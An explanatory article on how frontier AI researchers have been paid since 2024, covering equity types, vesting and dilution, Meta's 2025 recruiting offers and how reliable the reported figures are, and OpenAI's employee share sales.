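# Extreme pay and equity for frontier AI researchers since 2024

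## How frontier AI researchers are paid

Frontier AI researchers are the scientists and engineers who design, train and test the most capable AI systems. They work mainly at a few frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the superintelligence group at Meta. Since 2024 these labs have made very large offers to compete for a small pool of researchers. Lutz (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam*, reported Meta pay packages of up to $300 million over four years.

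Most pay on this scale comes as equity, an ownership stake in the company held as shares, options or units that turn into shares. The equity's price changes, employees gain ownership of it gradually, and they can sell it only at certain times, so two researchers with the same headline figure can end up with very different amounts of money.

### The parts of a package

Salary is the simplest part of pay and, for the best-paid people, usually a small one. OpenAI's salaries start above $200,000 for many roles, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). A signing bonus is a one-off payment for joining, which recruits often have to repay if they leave early. A retention bonus goes to people who are still employed on an agreed date.

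Equity takes several forms. Morgan Stanley's *Liquidity Event Glossary of Terms* defines a restricted stock unit, or RSU, as a promise to deliver company shares on a specified event or date. The employee pays nothing for the share, so an RSU has value as long as the share does. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price, which is typically the market price on the day of the grant. An option with a strike price of $100 yields a gain of $300 if the share price is $400, but nothing if it is $90, when an RSU would still be worth $90. Options also expire, typically after ten years, or sooner if the employee leaves.

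OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and when it set up a for-profit arm, it capped what investors and staff could earn from it. For years it granted employees its own form of compensation, profit participation units (PPUs). Raines, in *OpenAI isn't selling equity* (2024), described them as a right to a percentage of future profits without ownership of the company. A quarter of the units vested each year, employees did not have to buy them, and OpenAI valued them at the price investors had most recently paid staff for them. At one stage, the cap limited their growth to ten times their original value. OpenAI was losing money, and Raines noted that if it never made a profit, a unit would be worth only what a more optimistic buyer would pay. *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a brochure for OpenAI staff from the wealth adviser Aspiriant, says the company has since converted the units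 into common stock and often grants RSUs instead.

### From a grant to money

Granted equity usually vests, or becomes the employee's own, over a set period, commonly four years. Many vesting schedules begin with a cliff, the minimum time an employee must stay before any equity vests. On a four-year schedule with a one-year cliff, the first quarter of the grant vests on the first anniversary, and an employee who leaves a week earlier gets none of it. Carta's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* describes the cliff as a tool that tech start-ups have used for decades to retain employees.

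Some labs have dropped the vesting cliff. OpenAI cut the wait from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff that December that it was ending the cliff altogether, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Elon Musk's xAI made a similar change in summer 2025. OpenAI's reported aim was to let new staff take risks without fearing dismissal before their first equity arrived (Nusca, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, 2025).

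A grant's value depends on the company's valuation, which is the price of the whole company implied by the price of one share. In a private company, that share price is usually what the latest investors paid for preferred shares, and Carta explains that the valuation after a funding round is based on it. Employees mostly hold common stock. The SEC (2024), the US securities regulator, notes that if the company is sold, common stockholders usually receive money only after lenders and preferred stockholders. A headline valuation can therefore overstate the value of an employee's shares. For tax purposes, private companies in the United States get a separate valuation from independent experts, which A&O Shearman's *Glossary* lists as a 409A valuation.

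Holders also face dilution. When a company issues new shares to raise money or pay staff, each existing share represents a smaller fraction of the company.

Vested shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash. The owner normally has to wait for a merger, a stock market listing or a sale arranged by the company, such as a tender offer, in which staff may sell shares at a set price to investors or to the company itself. If staff offer more shares than the buyer will take, each may be able to sell only a portion. After an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock market, a lock-up limits when insiders may sell, most often for 180 days. Some companies release the shares in stages. Anthropic (2026) priced its IPO at $83 a share, with trading due to start on 19 November. Some employee shares could be sold on the first day and others were to follow in batches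 over the next year, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

When employees owe tax on their equity depends on its type. In the United States, restricted stock, meaning shares that an employee holds but could still forfeit, is normally taxed when it vests, though the holder can elect to pay at the grant date instead. RSUs are taxed as ordinary income, like salary, when the shares are delivered. Employees of a private company could then owe tax on shares they cannot yet sell, so many private companies deliver the shares only at a tender offer or an IPO. Aspiriant warns OpenAI staff that tax on the newer RSUs may fall due at such an event, often with a compulsory sale of some shares to cover it. Gains on the older PPUs typically count as capital gains, which US law taxes at lower rates if the owner has held the asset for over a year.

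### A worked example

A hypothetical private company has one billion shares worth $100 each, which values it at $100 billion. It grants a new researcher 20,000 RSUs, worth $2 million, that vest over four years, with a one-year cliff and monthly vesting after that. Her grant is 0.002 per cent of the company.

Over the next twelve months the company issues 250 million new shares to investors and staff, and the last investors to buy pay $400 a share. There are now 1.25 billion shares, so the company is valued at $500 billion. The new shares dilute her stake by 20 per cent, to 0.0016 per cent, and her whole grant is worth $8 million. Multiplying her original $2 million by the fivefold rise in valuation would give $10 million, which is too high because it ignores dilution.

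On her first anniversary 5,000 units vest, worth $2 million at the new price, but she cannot spend any of it yet. If the company holds a tender offer that month but admits only people whose units are more than two years old, a rule that Fortune (2024) reported in a sale of OpenAI staff shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank, she sells nothing. If she may offer all 5,000 but staff want to sell twice as many shares as the buyer wants, she sells 2,500 for $1 million. If tax is due only on the shares she sells, at an illustrative rate of 40 per cent, she keeps $600,000, which is all the cash she has so far received from the "$8 million grant".

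The price of leaving depends on the date. The table values all her shares at $400, whenever she goes.

| When she leaves | Units vested | Value she keeps | Value she gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months, one-year cliff | 0 | $0 | $8 million |
| 11 months, no cliff | 4,583 | $1.83 million | $6.17 million |
| 1 year | 5,000 | $2 million | $6 million |
| 2 years | 10,000 | $4 million | $4 million |
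| 4 years | 20,000 | $8 million | $0 |

She joined for $500,000 of stock a year. After the share price rose, each further year brings her $2 million without any new grant. A rival that wants to hire her after one year would have to replace $6 million of unvested stock before offering her any improvement, which is one reason companies offer large signing bonuses. If the share price fell back to $100, the same unvested stock would be worth $1.5 million and she would be much cheaper to hire away.

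### Four figures that press reports mix up

This one researcher could appear in the press under four different numbers, each of them correct.

Pay offered is what a company proposes before anyone signs, often the total of salary, bonuses and stock over several years. For example, a $300,000 salary plus $2 million in bonuses and stock over four years comes to $3.2 million, or $800,000 a year, and a headline might use either number. Meta's reported $300 million is an offer of this kind. The make-up of Meta's offers is in dispute. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of $100 million signing bonuses, while other reports cited by Lutz doubted that the offers included signing bonuses.

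Equity granted is the stock a company has awarded, valued on the day of the award. Hers is $2 million. The nearest published figure for a whole workforce is stock-based compensation, the accounting cost of the equity a company grants its staff in a period. Fore, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, gives an average of $1.5 million per employee at OpenAI in 2025. That average covers roughly 4,000 people in all kinds of jobs, so it is a poor guide to what a leading researcher gets. It also measures the company's cost, and employees may not have sold any of their shares.

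Proceeds from equity sales are money actually received, $1 million before tax in her case. Reports of a sale may give the maximum planned rather than the amount sold. For example, SoftBank planned to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI stock at $210 a share, with about 400 current and former employees eligible to sell. Totals also don't show how unevenly the proceeds are divided. In a later OpenAI sale of $6.6 billion, about 75 of more than 600 sellers reached the limit of $30 million each, according to *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender*, a post by the share-trading platform Augment.

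Paper wealth is the value of everything a person holds at some later price, whether or not they can sell it. Hers is $8 million with unvested units and $2 million without them, and reporters seldom specify which they are counting. The largest figures in this subject are for paper wealth. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, put the combined holdings of about 5,300 Anthropic employees at a reported $232 billion, or some $44 million each on average. Such a sum can change within hours. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $88.30 on the second, so a holding valued at the opening price lost about a fifth of its value in two days.

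### Pay around the start of 2024

The figures in this paragraph are historical and useful only as a baseline. Informal estimates from about 2024 put pay for a mid-level researcher or engineer at a large AI lab at $800,000 to $900,000 a year, roughly two thirds of it in equity. One example of an OpenAI offer from the PPU years included $2 million of units over four years, the same size as the hypothetical grant above. OpenAI's valuation doubled in a year to reach $157 billion by December 2024, from an implied $80 billion or so. By February 2026, Fore cited a reported $830 billion. Much of the later wealth therefore came from ordinary grants that rose in value, and would have existed without any record offers. Pay did not jump for everyone. In July 2025, while Meta was making its largest offers, Lutz gave the usual range for Meta's research scientists as $305,000 to $581,000 a year.

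### Two questions about the money

Many people at the labs expect their work to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. If such a system arrived, pay for skilled work might fall sharply while assets kept or gained value. A few years of lab pay could then look like a last chance for researchers to build wealth from their skills. Do researchers take these jobs to secure their own position before AGI, or do they come for the work, the colleagues and the mission, with the money secondary?

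Equity can also affect three loyalties that a researcher may hold at once: to her employer, to its share price and to the public. Vesting is meant to keep researchers loyal to their employer, but a large sale of shares may weaken that loyalty. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* what the new wealth would mean for the company's ability to keep its staff. Loyalty to the share price can outlast the job, because a researcher who joins a competitor but keeps her old stock still gains when her former employer does well. Loyalty to the public matters because researchers may learn of a dangerous result long before outsiders do. A researcher with most of her savings in the company has a conflict of interest when she has to decide whether a model is safe to release, or whether to warn people that it is not.

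## Meta's 2025 offers to researchers

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, made the largest pay offers of this period in the summer of 2025. It had plenty of money but was falling behind in AI. Developers gave its newest language model, Llama 4, a lukewarm reception, and several of its top AI researchers had left in recent years, according to Nolan (2025), in *Meta’s $100 million signing bonuses for OpenAI staff*. Quartz's *Sam Altman says Meta is dangling $100 million signing bonuses* also cites management struggles and disappointing products. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, decided to recruit a team of about 50 people to work on superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people in virtually every field. Goldman (2025), in *Meta’s ‘superintelligence’ effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble*, called the plan a bold bid for relevance.

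### The Scale AI deal

Zuckerberg began by hiring Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old chief executive of Scale AI, to run the new team. Wang moved to Meta when it bought 49 per cent of Scale, which prepares training data for AI developers, for $14.3 billion in June 2025 (O'Brien, 2025, *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*). That price values the whole of Scale at about $29 billion.

The $14.3 billion bought Meta a stake in Scale, though it is sometimes taken for the cost of hiring Wang. Bort and Temkin (2025) explain in *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers* that Scale passed the money on to its shareholders as a cash dividend. They thought Wang's portion was probably more than $100 million, since he was almost certainly a major shareholder. That money paid him for shares he already owned, so it should be counted separately from salary or new Meta stock.

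Meta used a similar method to hire two other executives, Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman. Gross ran Safe Superintelligence, a start-up he had founded with OpenAI's former chief scientist, and Friedman had run the software site GitHub. Before hiring them, Zuckerberg agreed to buy their venture capital firm, NFDG, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

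On 30 June Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, which brought together all of the company's AI teams. eWeek's *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division* lists these as the existing research group FAIR, the Llama developers, the product teams and a new lab for the next generation of models. Most of the famous recruits were meant for the new lab, which Meta named TBD Lab.

### Zuckerberg's recruiting

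Zuckerberg did much of the recruiting himself, working from a list of candidates. PYMNTS's *Top AI Researchers Field Hundred-Million-Dollar Offers Amid Talent War* describes them as people with a doctorate in a relevant field, experience at a top lab and notable research. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that he phoned them and visited some at home, occasionally bringing homemade soup. Several of the people Zuckerberg called told Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, that the offers started at $2 million a year, a small fraction of the largest ones.

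Zuckerberg offered researchers computing power as well as money. They need many chips to test their ideas, and in most labs they compete with colleagues to use them. Zuckerberg said in July that having "the most compute per researcher" helped Meta attract the best people, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley*.

The table gives the main recruits whom the press named that summer.

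| Came from | Recruits |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Shengjia Zhao (a creator of ChatGPT), Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Hongyu Ren, Yuanzhi Li |
| OpenAI, reasoning models | Trapit Bansal, Jason Wei, Hyung Won Chung |
| OpenAI, Zurich office | Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov, Xiaohua Zhai |
| Google | Jack Rae, Pei Sun |
| Apple | Ruoming Pang, head of the team building its AI models |
| Start-ups | Alexandr Wang (Scale AI), Daniel Gross (Safe Superintelligence), Johan Schalkwyk (Sesame AI), Matt Deitke |

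OpenAI lost the most people to Meta. Fortune reported that four of them (Yu, Bi, Zhao and Ren) signed with Meta on Friday, 27 June. Seven of the 11 new colleagues on a list Wang published had previously worked at OpenAI.

### How reliable the figures are

The reported sums all come from executives with something to gain, from recruits, and from unnamed people who talked to reporters, rather than from published contracts.

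The best-supported claim, and the most modest, is that Meta offered a few senior people packages worth about $100 million each in total. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, came close to confirming this at a staff meeting on 26 June, when he responded to Altman's claim about $100 million signing bonuses. According to a recording or account of the meeting obtained by the technology site The Verge, Bosworth said that only a small number of leadership roles commanded such a premium and that the terms were "all these different things" rather than a single payment on signing. He had a reason to play the offers down, since he was talking to colleagues who had not received one. The sum is still plausible. Bort and Temkin point out that most of Meta's named officers already earned $20 million to $24 million a year, so $100 million over four years would put a new leader at roughly their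 level.

Ruoming Pang's package is the best-documented large one. Fortune (2025) carried a Bloomberg report, based on people with knowledge of the matter, that put it at tens of millions of dollars a year. Bloomberg later reported a total of $200 million over several years. This is consistent with the earlier figure, since $200 million over four years is $50 million a year. Apple did not try to match the offer, which exceeded what Apple paid anyone except its chief executive, Tim Cook. Pang could earn the full $200 million only if he stayed at Meta and met the conditions, but he left.

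WIRED reported that Meta offered some researchers up to $300 million over four years. According to WIRED, some recruits could get more than $100 million in the first year, with that year's stock vesting immediately. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) and other outlets repeated the $300 million figure, but they cited WIRED and so add no independent evidence. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called such statements false and said that people had misrepresented the company's pay packages "all over the place". Zuckerberg said that many of the specific numbers were inaccurate, but acknowledged "an absolute premium for the best and most talented people". Neither man published a correct number. The $300 million is therefore best read as a disputed report of the highest offers, and it gives little indication of what a typical recruit received.

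Altman's claim is the weakest of the well-known claims about Meta's offers. On a podcast in June, he said Meta had made "giant offers to a lot of people on our team", with $100 million signing bonuses and more than that in yearly pay. He may have heard this from his own staff, but he was describing a rival's private offers and had an interest in making that rival look desperate. Lucas Beyer had just left OpenAI for Meta with two colleagues from Zurich. He called the story "fake news" and wrote that they had not received $100 million for signing, though he could speak only for the three of them.

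Altman and the Meta executives may have disagreed partly because they used different terms for some of the same offers. If a researcher is granted $100 million of stock in a publicly traded company and it vests on her first day, she can sell it almost immediately, so she might well call it a signing bonus even though a lawyer would call it equity. This would not support Altman's suggestion that Meta was making such offers to many people.

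### Matt Deitke and Andrew Tulloch

One of the two individual offers that drew most of the attention went to Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher who had recently helped found a start-up. *AI researchers are negotiating US$250mil pay packages. Just like NBA stars* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports that Deitke declined Zuckerberg's first offer of about $125 million, then accepted one from Meta of about $250 million over four years. Deitke confirmed to GeekWire that Zuckerberg had contacted him personally and that an offer followed soon after, but gave no details. The hiring is therefore certain, but the amount depends on the newspaper's sources. Stone and Zuckerberg made their general denials earlier in July, before the New York Times published its figure.

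Andrew Tulloch co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. According to Entrepreneur, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta offered him as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years and that he turned it down. WIRED separately reported that several of the start-up's staff received offers ranging from $200 million to over $1 billion, and that they refused them all. TechRepublic's *Meta's Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (2025) quotes Stone's reply that Meta had approached only "a handful of people" there and that "while there was one sizeable offer, the details are off".

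"As much as" means the figure is a maximum, which usually assumes that the recruit stays for the full term and meets every target, and that the share price rises. Spread evenly over six years, $1.5 billion would be $250 million a year, but any guaranteed amount could be far lower.

Tulloch joined Meta a few months later. Nobody has established that he did so on the terms he had refused, so it would be wrong to say he received $1.5 billion.

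### Why a company might pay this much

A large lab's biggest expense is computing. If a lab spends $10 billion a year on chips and electricity, a researcher who finds a way to train the same models with 1 per cent less of both would save it $100 million a year. A four-year package of $300 million costs $75 million a year, so a saving of 0.75 per cent would cover it. The offer can be worthwhile even if the researcher might not succeed, because a one-in-ten chance of a 10 per cent saving has the same expected value as a certain saving of 1 per cent.

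Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, said that a person who could raise Meta's profit by 10 per cent would be underpaid at $100 million. Meta earned a profit of $62.4 billion in 2024, so such an increase would be worth over $6 billion a year.

Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) explains why a few performers earn so much more than others who are nearly as good. One reason is that quantity is a poor substitute for quality, since hearing several mediocre singers does not add up to one outstanding performance. The other is that a recording lets one singer serve millions of listeners at little extra cost. When both conditions hold, the best performer can take most of the market, and a small difference in talent produces a large difference in income. AI research closely resembles this, because ten ordinary researchers may never find what one exceptional researcher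 finds, and once she has found it, the lab can use it in every model it trains.

In the model Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier set out in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), a chief executive's talent raises a company's value by a percentage, so the same talent is worth more dollars at a larger company, and the largest companies hire the best people. They estimated that replacing the 250th-best chief executive with the best would raise a company's value by only 0.016 per cent, which is $240 million at a company worth $1.5 trillion.

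The model also gives a formula for pay. In its basic version,

pay = *D* × (size of a typical large company)^(2/3) × (size of the employer)^(1/3),

where *D* is a constant that reflects how scarce talent is. If one employer grows sixfold while the others stay the same, its chief executive's pay rises by a factor of 6^(1/3), or about 1.8. If all large companies grow sixfold, pay rises sixfold, which matches what happened to American chief executives between 1980 and 2003. Most of the increase comes from the growth of the other companies that might hire the same person. Gabaix and Landier were writing about managers, and nobody has fitted their numbers to AI researchers. But the reasoning suggests why pay would jump when several very rich companies began to want the same few hundred people at once.

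The supply of such researchers also grows slowly. Much of the relevant skill comes from running experiments on very large computer systems that only a few companies own, so a talented graduate student cannot acquire that experience alone, even if the pay on offer is high.

### Weaknesses in the argument

The calculation credits one person with an entire improvement, but a large model is the work of a team, and a lab seldom knows what would have happened without a given member. If a researcher's colleagues would have found the same saving six months later, her contribution is worth half a year of benefit, or $50 million in the example, instead of $100 million for each year she stays.

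Paying fifty people $75 million a year each would cost $3.75 billion, so they would have to cut a $10 billion computing budget by more than a third to cover their pay. Savings on computing can therefore justify a few such packages much more easily than fifty, which is consistent with Bosworth's account of a small number of exceptional offers and with the $2 million starting point that Das described. A much larger computing budget could justify more of them. Zuckerberg has spoken of spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, and even fifty top packages would be small by comparison.

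Research ideas also spread to competitors. A method that saves computing may fit into a few sentences, and researchers publish, talk to friends and change employers. Pang worked for Apple, Meta and OpenAI within a year. Once competitors know the method, Meta still saves on chips, but the method no longer gives it an advantage over them. The spread of ideas can also raise pay, because a company that hires from a competitor gets someone who has seen what worked there and, often more usefully, what failed.

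A researcher's value to Meta sets the most it should pay, but the price depends on who else is bidding. Suppose Meta values a researcher at $300 million and no other lab values her at more than $120 million. Meta needs to offer only a little over $120 million, plus enough to make up for any stock she would forfeit by moving. If another lab also comes to value her at $300 million, the price rises to nearly that level without any change in her abilities. Bosworth made a similar point on CNBC in June 2025, as quoted in Barron's *Tech Trader*: "The market is setting a rate here for a level of talent." Researchers helped set that rate by comparing offers with one another and asking other labs to beat them.

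When several bidders compete for something of uncertain value, the most optimistic bidder tends to win and may overpay, which economists call the winner's curse. Meta's risk of overpaying was high because nobody could measure in 2025 what a superintelligence researcher would add to its profits. Goldfarb concluded of the researchers that it was "not obvious that they're being over- or underpaid".

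Calculating one researcher's value leaves out other effects of hiring her. A famous recruit attracts others who want to work with her, and losing her may slow a competitor down. But existing employees learn what the newcomers earn. Amy Anton, a former Google DeepMind recruiter who now recruits for the investment firm Lightspeed, warned that public contests for stars could leave existing staff feeling undervalued. She also doubted the worth of "a trophy case of researchers" who did not work well together. Meta could accept many of these problems if it believed that its whole business depended on catching up.

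### Stock that vests at once

Accelerated vesting weakens an employee's reason to stay. The next table compares two vesting schedules for a $300 million grant to a hypothetical researcher, assuming a constant share price. In one, the stock vests evenly over four years after a one-year cliff. In the other, $100 million vests on her first day and the remaining $200 million evenly over years two to four.

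| When she leaves | Keeps, with even vesting | Keeps, with $100 million at once |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | $0 | $100 million |
| 1 year | $75 million | $100 million |
| 2 years | $150 million | $167 million |
| 4 years | $300 million | $300 million |

The difference is greatest in the first year. With even vesting, staying from the seventh month to the twelfth earns her $75 million. If the stock vested on arrival, those five months would earn her only her salary, unless she had to repay some of the stock for leaving early. After the first year, she earns similar amounts by staying under either version, $75 million a year under the first and about $67 million under the second. But under the second version she is already rich by then, so another $67 million may matter less to her.

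Researchers who left OpenAI or Anthropic often gave up unvested stock that was rising quickly in value, and the simplest way for Meta to compensate them was with stock they could sell at once. A listed company can make such an offer more convincingly than a private one. Fortune (2026) reports that both Google and Meta used accelerated vesting, which let some researchers turn stock into cash within months.

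Bloomberg's account of the contracts differs from WIRED's. It describes a salary, a signing bonus and stock, which typically depends on performance and may take more than four years to vest. Someone who leaves early could therefore forfeit a large amount. Meta might also vary the payout with its share price. Both reports could be accurate, since Meta negotiated with each recruit separately and may have paid the most sought-after people quickly while requiring others to stay longer. A reported total alone does not show which kind of contract a recruit received.

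### Who refused, and why

Several of the people Zuckerberg most wanted turned him down. Noam Brown, a leading researcher at OpenAI, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, reportedly did so in the first weeks. Altman said in mid-June that "none of our best people" had accepted Meta's offers, but within two weeks Meta had hired at least eight researchers from OpenAI, including Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT.

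Altman said those who stayed thought OpenAI had a better chance of building superintelligence and might end up as the more valuable company. He also argued that recruits who came for the pay, with less regard for the work or the mission, would not make a good culture. Altman was speaking as their employer, and the researchers who refused Meta's offers might have explained their decisions differently. But they could turn Meta down and still become rich from OpenAI stock. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in late 2024 and at about $730 billion, before the new investment, in February 2026. A researcher who held $20 million of its stock over that period would have ended up with roughly $93 million, somewhat less after dilution.

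The same caution applies to Thinking Machines Lab. TechRepublic suggested that its staff refused Meta's offers because of their mission, which may be right, but they also owned part of a young company that could have grown many times over. Elon Musk openly made this argument about equity when his company xAI hired more than a dozen people from Meta. He called Meta's offers "insane" and promised that xAI's stock had more room to grow. Refusing Meta's offer shows that someone preferred what they had, including its possible future price, but it is weak evidence that money did not matter to them.

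Some refusals were just a stage in bargaining. Meta doubled its offer to Deitke after he first refused, and Tulloch joined the company a few months after refusing. Anthropic declined to match Meta's offers to individuals, while OpenAI raised pay.

### Who stayed

The first reports of departures came in August 2025, only weeks after the lab opened, and overstated the losses. Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal, two of the people said to have quit TBD Lab, had never started work there, according to *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*, an article from The Verge. Others, such as Chaya Nayak, who left for OpenAI, had worked elsewhere in Meta's AI organisation. Meta had not hired them for the new lab, so they were not failed hires.

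Later losses were more serious. Even one of the largest known packages did not keep Pang at Meta for a year. He left for OpenAI in early 2026 after about seven months, according to Reuters' *OpenAI hires ex-Apple models head from Meta*. He had led AI infrastructure, the systems the lab uses to train and run its models. If his reported $200 million had vested evenly each month over four years, he would have earned about $29 million and given up the other $171 million. His actual terms are private, as is anything OpenAI gave him to make up for the loss.

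Tulloch then left in September 2026. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reports that he had delayed his departure until Meta launched Muse, its new family of models and its AI assistant. Unlike Pang, he saw a major piece of work through first, but he still left long before the end of a six-year contract of the kind he had once refused. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that several prized recruits left Meta quickly, some for OpenAI.

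Wang was still leading the effort that September. It is harder to establish whether most of the others were still at Meta. No departure had become widely known for Deitke, Zhao or Beyer, but this is only mild evidence that they had stayed, since newspapers report when a famous researcher leaves but rarely when one stays. Meta also kept recruiting, and in August 2026 it hired Luke Metz, who had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines Lab and then returned to OpenAI (Fried (2026), in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*).

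### How the models fared

The lab released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, a little over nine months after Zuckerberg announced the new organisation. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026) reports that Meta had released four versions by 2 September, and that the strongest, Muse Spark 1.3, ranked third in the world on a widely used index of AI ability, behind two of Anthropic's Claude models. At that point only Meta's partners could use Muse Spark 1.3.

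In October Meta released a larger model, Muse Wonder, and, for subscribers to its coding tool, a more powerful version called Muse Wonder Full. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) gives the Full version 56 points on the index, above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and two points below the leader, Claude Opus 5.5.

A harder version of the index appeared two weeks later, and Meta did worse on it. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Google's best model came next with 50, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), which compiles the index. The standard Muse Wonder scored 44. Meta did better on price. Its small model Muse Ember, released in November, matched Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.14 per task, compared with $0.41 for Haiku, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).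 The lower price is some sign of the efficiency that expensive researchers are supposed to bring, although Meta sets its own prices and can afford to sell below cost.

Meta had gone from the disappointment of Llama 4 to within reach of the leaders in about a year and a half. The new recruits' contribution is impossible to separate from everything else that changed. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes a complete rebuilding of its AI work and a new data centre, Prometheus, that draws about a gigawatt of power, and it credits teams from across the company. Pang had left for a competitor before the first Muse model came out, so some of his work may have helped Meta after he was gone.

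## OpenAI's stock pay and employee share sales

OpenAI was at a disadvantage when Meta tried to hire its researchers in 2025 because they could usually sell their OpenAI stock only when the company arranged a sale. Current and former employees sold about $15 billion of equity in three large sales between December 2024 and August 2026.

| | December 2024 | October 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
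| Buyer | SoftBank | Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Dragoneer, MGX, T. Rowe Price | OpenAI |
| Valuation | $157 billion | $500 billion | $852 billion |
| Price per share | $210 | unknown | unknown |
| Who could sell | Current and former staff, after two years | Current and former staff, after two years | Current and former staff |
| Cap per person | $10 million | $30 million | unknown |
| People | About 400 eligible | More than 600 sellers | unknown |
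| Amount sold | About $1.5 billion | $6.6 billion | About $7 billion |

### SoftBank's purchase in December 2024

SoftBank offered $210 a share, the price investors had paid in a funding round that October. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge*, attributed the terms to one person with knowledge of the deal. Holders had until 24 December to decide whether to sell vested stock that OpenAI had issued to them more than two years earlier. The roughly 400 people who qualified held $2 billion of eligible stock, an average of $5 million each, so at most 200 could have reached the $10 million cap.

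SoftBank would buy no more than $1.6 billion, so up to $400 million of stock would have no buyer if everyone wanted to sell. In that case, current employees had priority, and OpenAI guaranteed former employees only that they could sell at least $2 million each. Sharecast News (2025) put the final amount at $1.5 billion, but that may be the planned size, because the report dated the deal to November, when news of the plan first came out and staff had not yet chosen how much to sell.

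In earlier sales, OpenAI had made it harder for former employees to take part and had penalised those who went to competitors. It changed the policy in June 2024, soon after a public dispute over exit agreements that had put departing employees' vested equity at risk, and told staff that current and former employees could now participate equally. Goldman noted that under the new policy, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found its competitor Anthropic, seemed to qualify to sell any OpenAI stock they still owned.

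The old policy was a way to keep people, because a researcher who joined a rival risked being unable to sell stock she had already earned. Under the new policy, a researcher who left gave up her unvested stock, as at most companies, but could expect to sell much of her vested stock.

### The October 2025 sale

SoftBank bought another $1 billion of employee shares in the summer of 2025, at a valuation of $300 billion (Clark, 2025, *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*). By the time that deal closed, OpenAI was discussing a much bigger sale at a valuation of $500 billion. Ignoring dilution, staff who sold in the summer got 60% of what the same shares would have brought in October.

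In the October sale, current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock to five investment groups at a $500 billion valuation. Ghaffary (2025) reported the sale for Bloomberg on 2 October in *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk’s SpaceX*, and a Reuters story published by RTÉ, *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale*, gave the same amount, valuation and buyers. Each report relied on a single unnamed person, possibly the same one. OpenAI's investors could not sell, so all the money went to current and former employees.

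The $6.6 billion share sale valued OpenAI at $500 billion, as Bloomberg and Reuters reported when the deal closed. Several later articles give different figures. The Cryptonomist's *$6.6B OpenAI secondary share sale values the company at $852B* (2026) uses the valuation from OpenAI's funding round of March 2026, five months after the sale. HODL FM and Particle.news' *OpenAI Employees Sell $6.6 Billion in Shares in Pre-IPO Tender* both put the valuation at about $400 billion.

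The error distorts estimates of what the sellers gave up. The $852 billion valuation of March 2026 includes $122 billion of new money, so investors valued the existing shares at $730 billion, 46 per cent more than in October. Stock sold for $30 million in October would have been worth nearly $44 million in March, or a little less if OpenAI issued other shares in between. Using $400 billion as the October valuation would nearly double the apparent gain, and using $852 billion would turn it into a loss.

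The number of sellers and the cap became public only in May 2026, when Berber Jin reported them in *The Wall Street Journal*. The sellers received an average of about $11 million each. About 75 of them, or one in eight, reached the $30 million cap and together received $2.25 billion, about a third of the total. The other 525 or so shared $4.35 billion, an average of about $8.3 million each, but a typical seller may have received much less.

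People could reach the $30 million cap without ever having received a very large offer. According to Particle.news, OpenAI's early grants had risen more than a hundredfold in value, so an early grant of $300,000 could have been enough.

The sale was also huge by the standards of other private companies. Carta, which manages share records for many start-ups, counted about $1.7 billion of share sales by current and former employees of private companies in all of 2025. OpenAI's October sale was nearly four times that, so Carta's count must leave it out.

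### The third that nobody sold

OpenAI first planned a sale of about $6 billion and then authorised $10.3 billion, of which about $3.7 billion (36 per cent) went unsold. Ghaffary's source suggested that the unsold portion could show confidence in the company's long-term prospects, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly closes new $6.6B secondary sale at $500B valuation* (2025) reported the same interpretation from inside OpenAI. Everyone offering this explanation had an interest in a high share price.

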